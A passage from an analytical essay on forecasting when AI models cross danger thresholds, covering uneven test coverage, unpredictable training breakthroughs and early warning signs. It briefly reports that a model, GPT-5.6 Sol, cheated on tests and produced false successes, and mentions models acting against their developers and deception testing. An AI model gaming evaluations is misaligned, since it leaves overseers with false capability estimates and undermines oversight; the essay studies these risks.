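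A missed precursor does less damage when the danger is misuse, because the developer can still test the finished model thoroughly before release, provided that nobody steals it first. When the danger is that the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, Barnett and Thiergart point out that testing after training may be too late, because the harm could occur during training or internal use.

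### How gaps in testing delay the warning

How late a warning arrives depends on which levels of danger the tests cover. Bova and colleagues place all dangers on one scale from 0 to 10 and estimate a model's level as the highest any test has detected. A test for a level above the model's real ability never detects that level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

If the tests detect danger at a constant rate $r$ along the scale, the estimate settles at about $1/r$ below the model's true level. In an example from Bova and colleagues, strong tests give an estimate half a unit too low, and weak tests, with a quarter of the detection rate, give one that is two units too low. If a unit is one doubling and takes four months, the estimates are 2 and 8 months late. A forecaster who knew $r$ could add $1/r$ back, so even weak tests give a correctable error if they cover every level equally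 well.

Uneven coverage is worse. Bova and colleagues set the danger threshold at 5 and calculate the chance that testers still haven't noticed that models crossed it by the time they reach the top of the scale.

| Coverage | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good at every level | almost 0% | just under 10% |
| Very sparse above level 6 | about 10% | about 40% |
| Threshold itself lies in the sparse part | over 80% | over 80% |

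In the last row, the quality of the tests at lower levels hardly matters. A developer whose tests have saturated below the threshold is in roughly this position.

Anyone who judged the tests by how quickly they had caught past crossings would prefer the set with sparse coverage above level 6, even though it misses more crossings. With the weak tests, the average delay before detection is 1.5 units when coverage is even and 1.27 units when it is sparse above level 6. The delay seems to improve because the average leaves out the crossings that testers never noticed, which rise from one in ten to four in ten.

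Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the level of today's best models and tests for more severe dangers. If testers pay only for tests near the current level, their estimates fall further behind over time. If they pay only for tests at the threshold, they see no trend leading up to it and may conclude that the threshold is far away.

The percentages are illustrative. Bova and colleagues considered applying the model to real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but found it hard to infer detection rates from the published results. They also assume that tests never give false alarms, but models that cheat on tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, can produce false successes. A real estimate could therefore be too high as well as too low.

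### Are training breakthroughs irreducible?

Irreducible error is the error that would remain even with the best measurement and method available at the time. Breakthroughs in AI training are the obvious candidate. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing current models can't predict a sudden advance, and that there may be too few generations of models before the dangerous ones for anyone to build a forecasting record. In BIN terms, the missing information doesn't exist yet, so training forecasters better or adding more of them wouldn't supply it.

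Forecasts can still account for how often breakthroughs happen, even if nobody can foresee a particular one. Suppose a method as important as reasoning training arrives at random, once every four years on average. The chance of at least one in the next 24 months is $1-e^{-0.5}$, or about 39%. If a breakthrough would bring a threshold forward from 24 months to 16, the average forecast is about 21 months, and the possible breakthrough adds about 4 months of uncertainty. Combined with the 8.4 months of uncertainty in the worked correction, the total is 9.2 months, so allowing for a breakthrough makes the forecast only slightly less precise.

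The weak point is the rate of one breakthrough in four years, which is a guess from very few cases. A forecaster who extends a trend since 2019 also risks counting the same kind of progress twice by shifting the date to allow for the average effect of future breakthroughs, because that trend already includes the effect of reasoning training. In that case it is safer to widen the range and leave the date alone.

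Testers could also, in principle, predict some apparent jumps in ability by recording partial success. Sarma and colleagues describe research on abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The jumps became smooth improvements when researchers measured the probability that models gave to the right answer, instead of counting answers as right or wrong.

Other early signs come from inside the companies. Barnett and Thiergart would track compute, model architecture, data quality, training setups and algorithms, and think this is feasible if developers have to report honestly. A method that already gives large gains while using little compute, as reasoning training did in 2024, would be a particularly useful sign because a developer can scale it up quickly.

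Growth in total compute alone would not have revealed reasoning training, although Sarma and colleagues rate compute as one of the most robust signals of AI progress. They consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, but it is also ambiguous, since companies may need more automation just to keep up their current pace.

Imperfect signs can still change a probability substantially. If breakthroughs happen once every four years on average, the chance of one in the next year is about 22%. Suppose some sign appears 70% of the time when a breakthrough is coming within a year, and 20% of the time when none is. Seeing the sign raises the chance to about 50%, and not seeing it lowers the chance to about 10%.

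Outsiders rarely see these signs. Sarma and colleagues note that competition makes companies reluctant to share such data voluntarily, and suggest that a trusted consortium could pass it to regulators or independent evaluators. Even then, the earliest warning would come from a developer's first promising experiments, perhaps only months before the model is finished. Better access could therefore make breakthroughs partly predictable for a threshold one year away, but the error cannot be reduced for a threshold five years away, because the relevant method may not have been invented yet.
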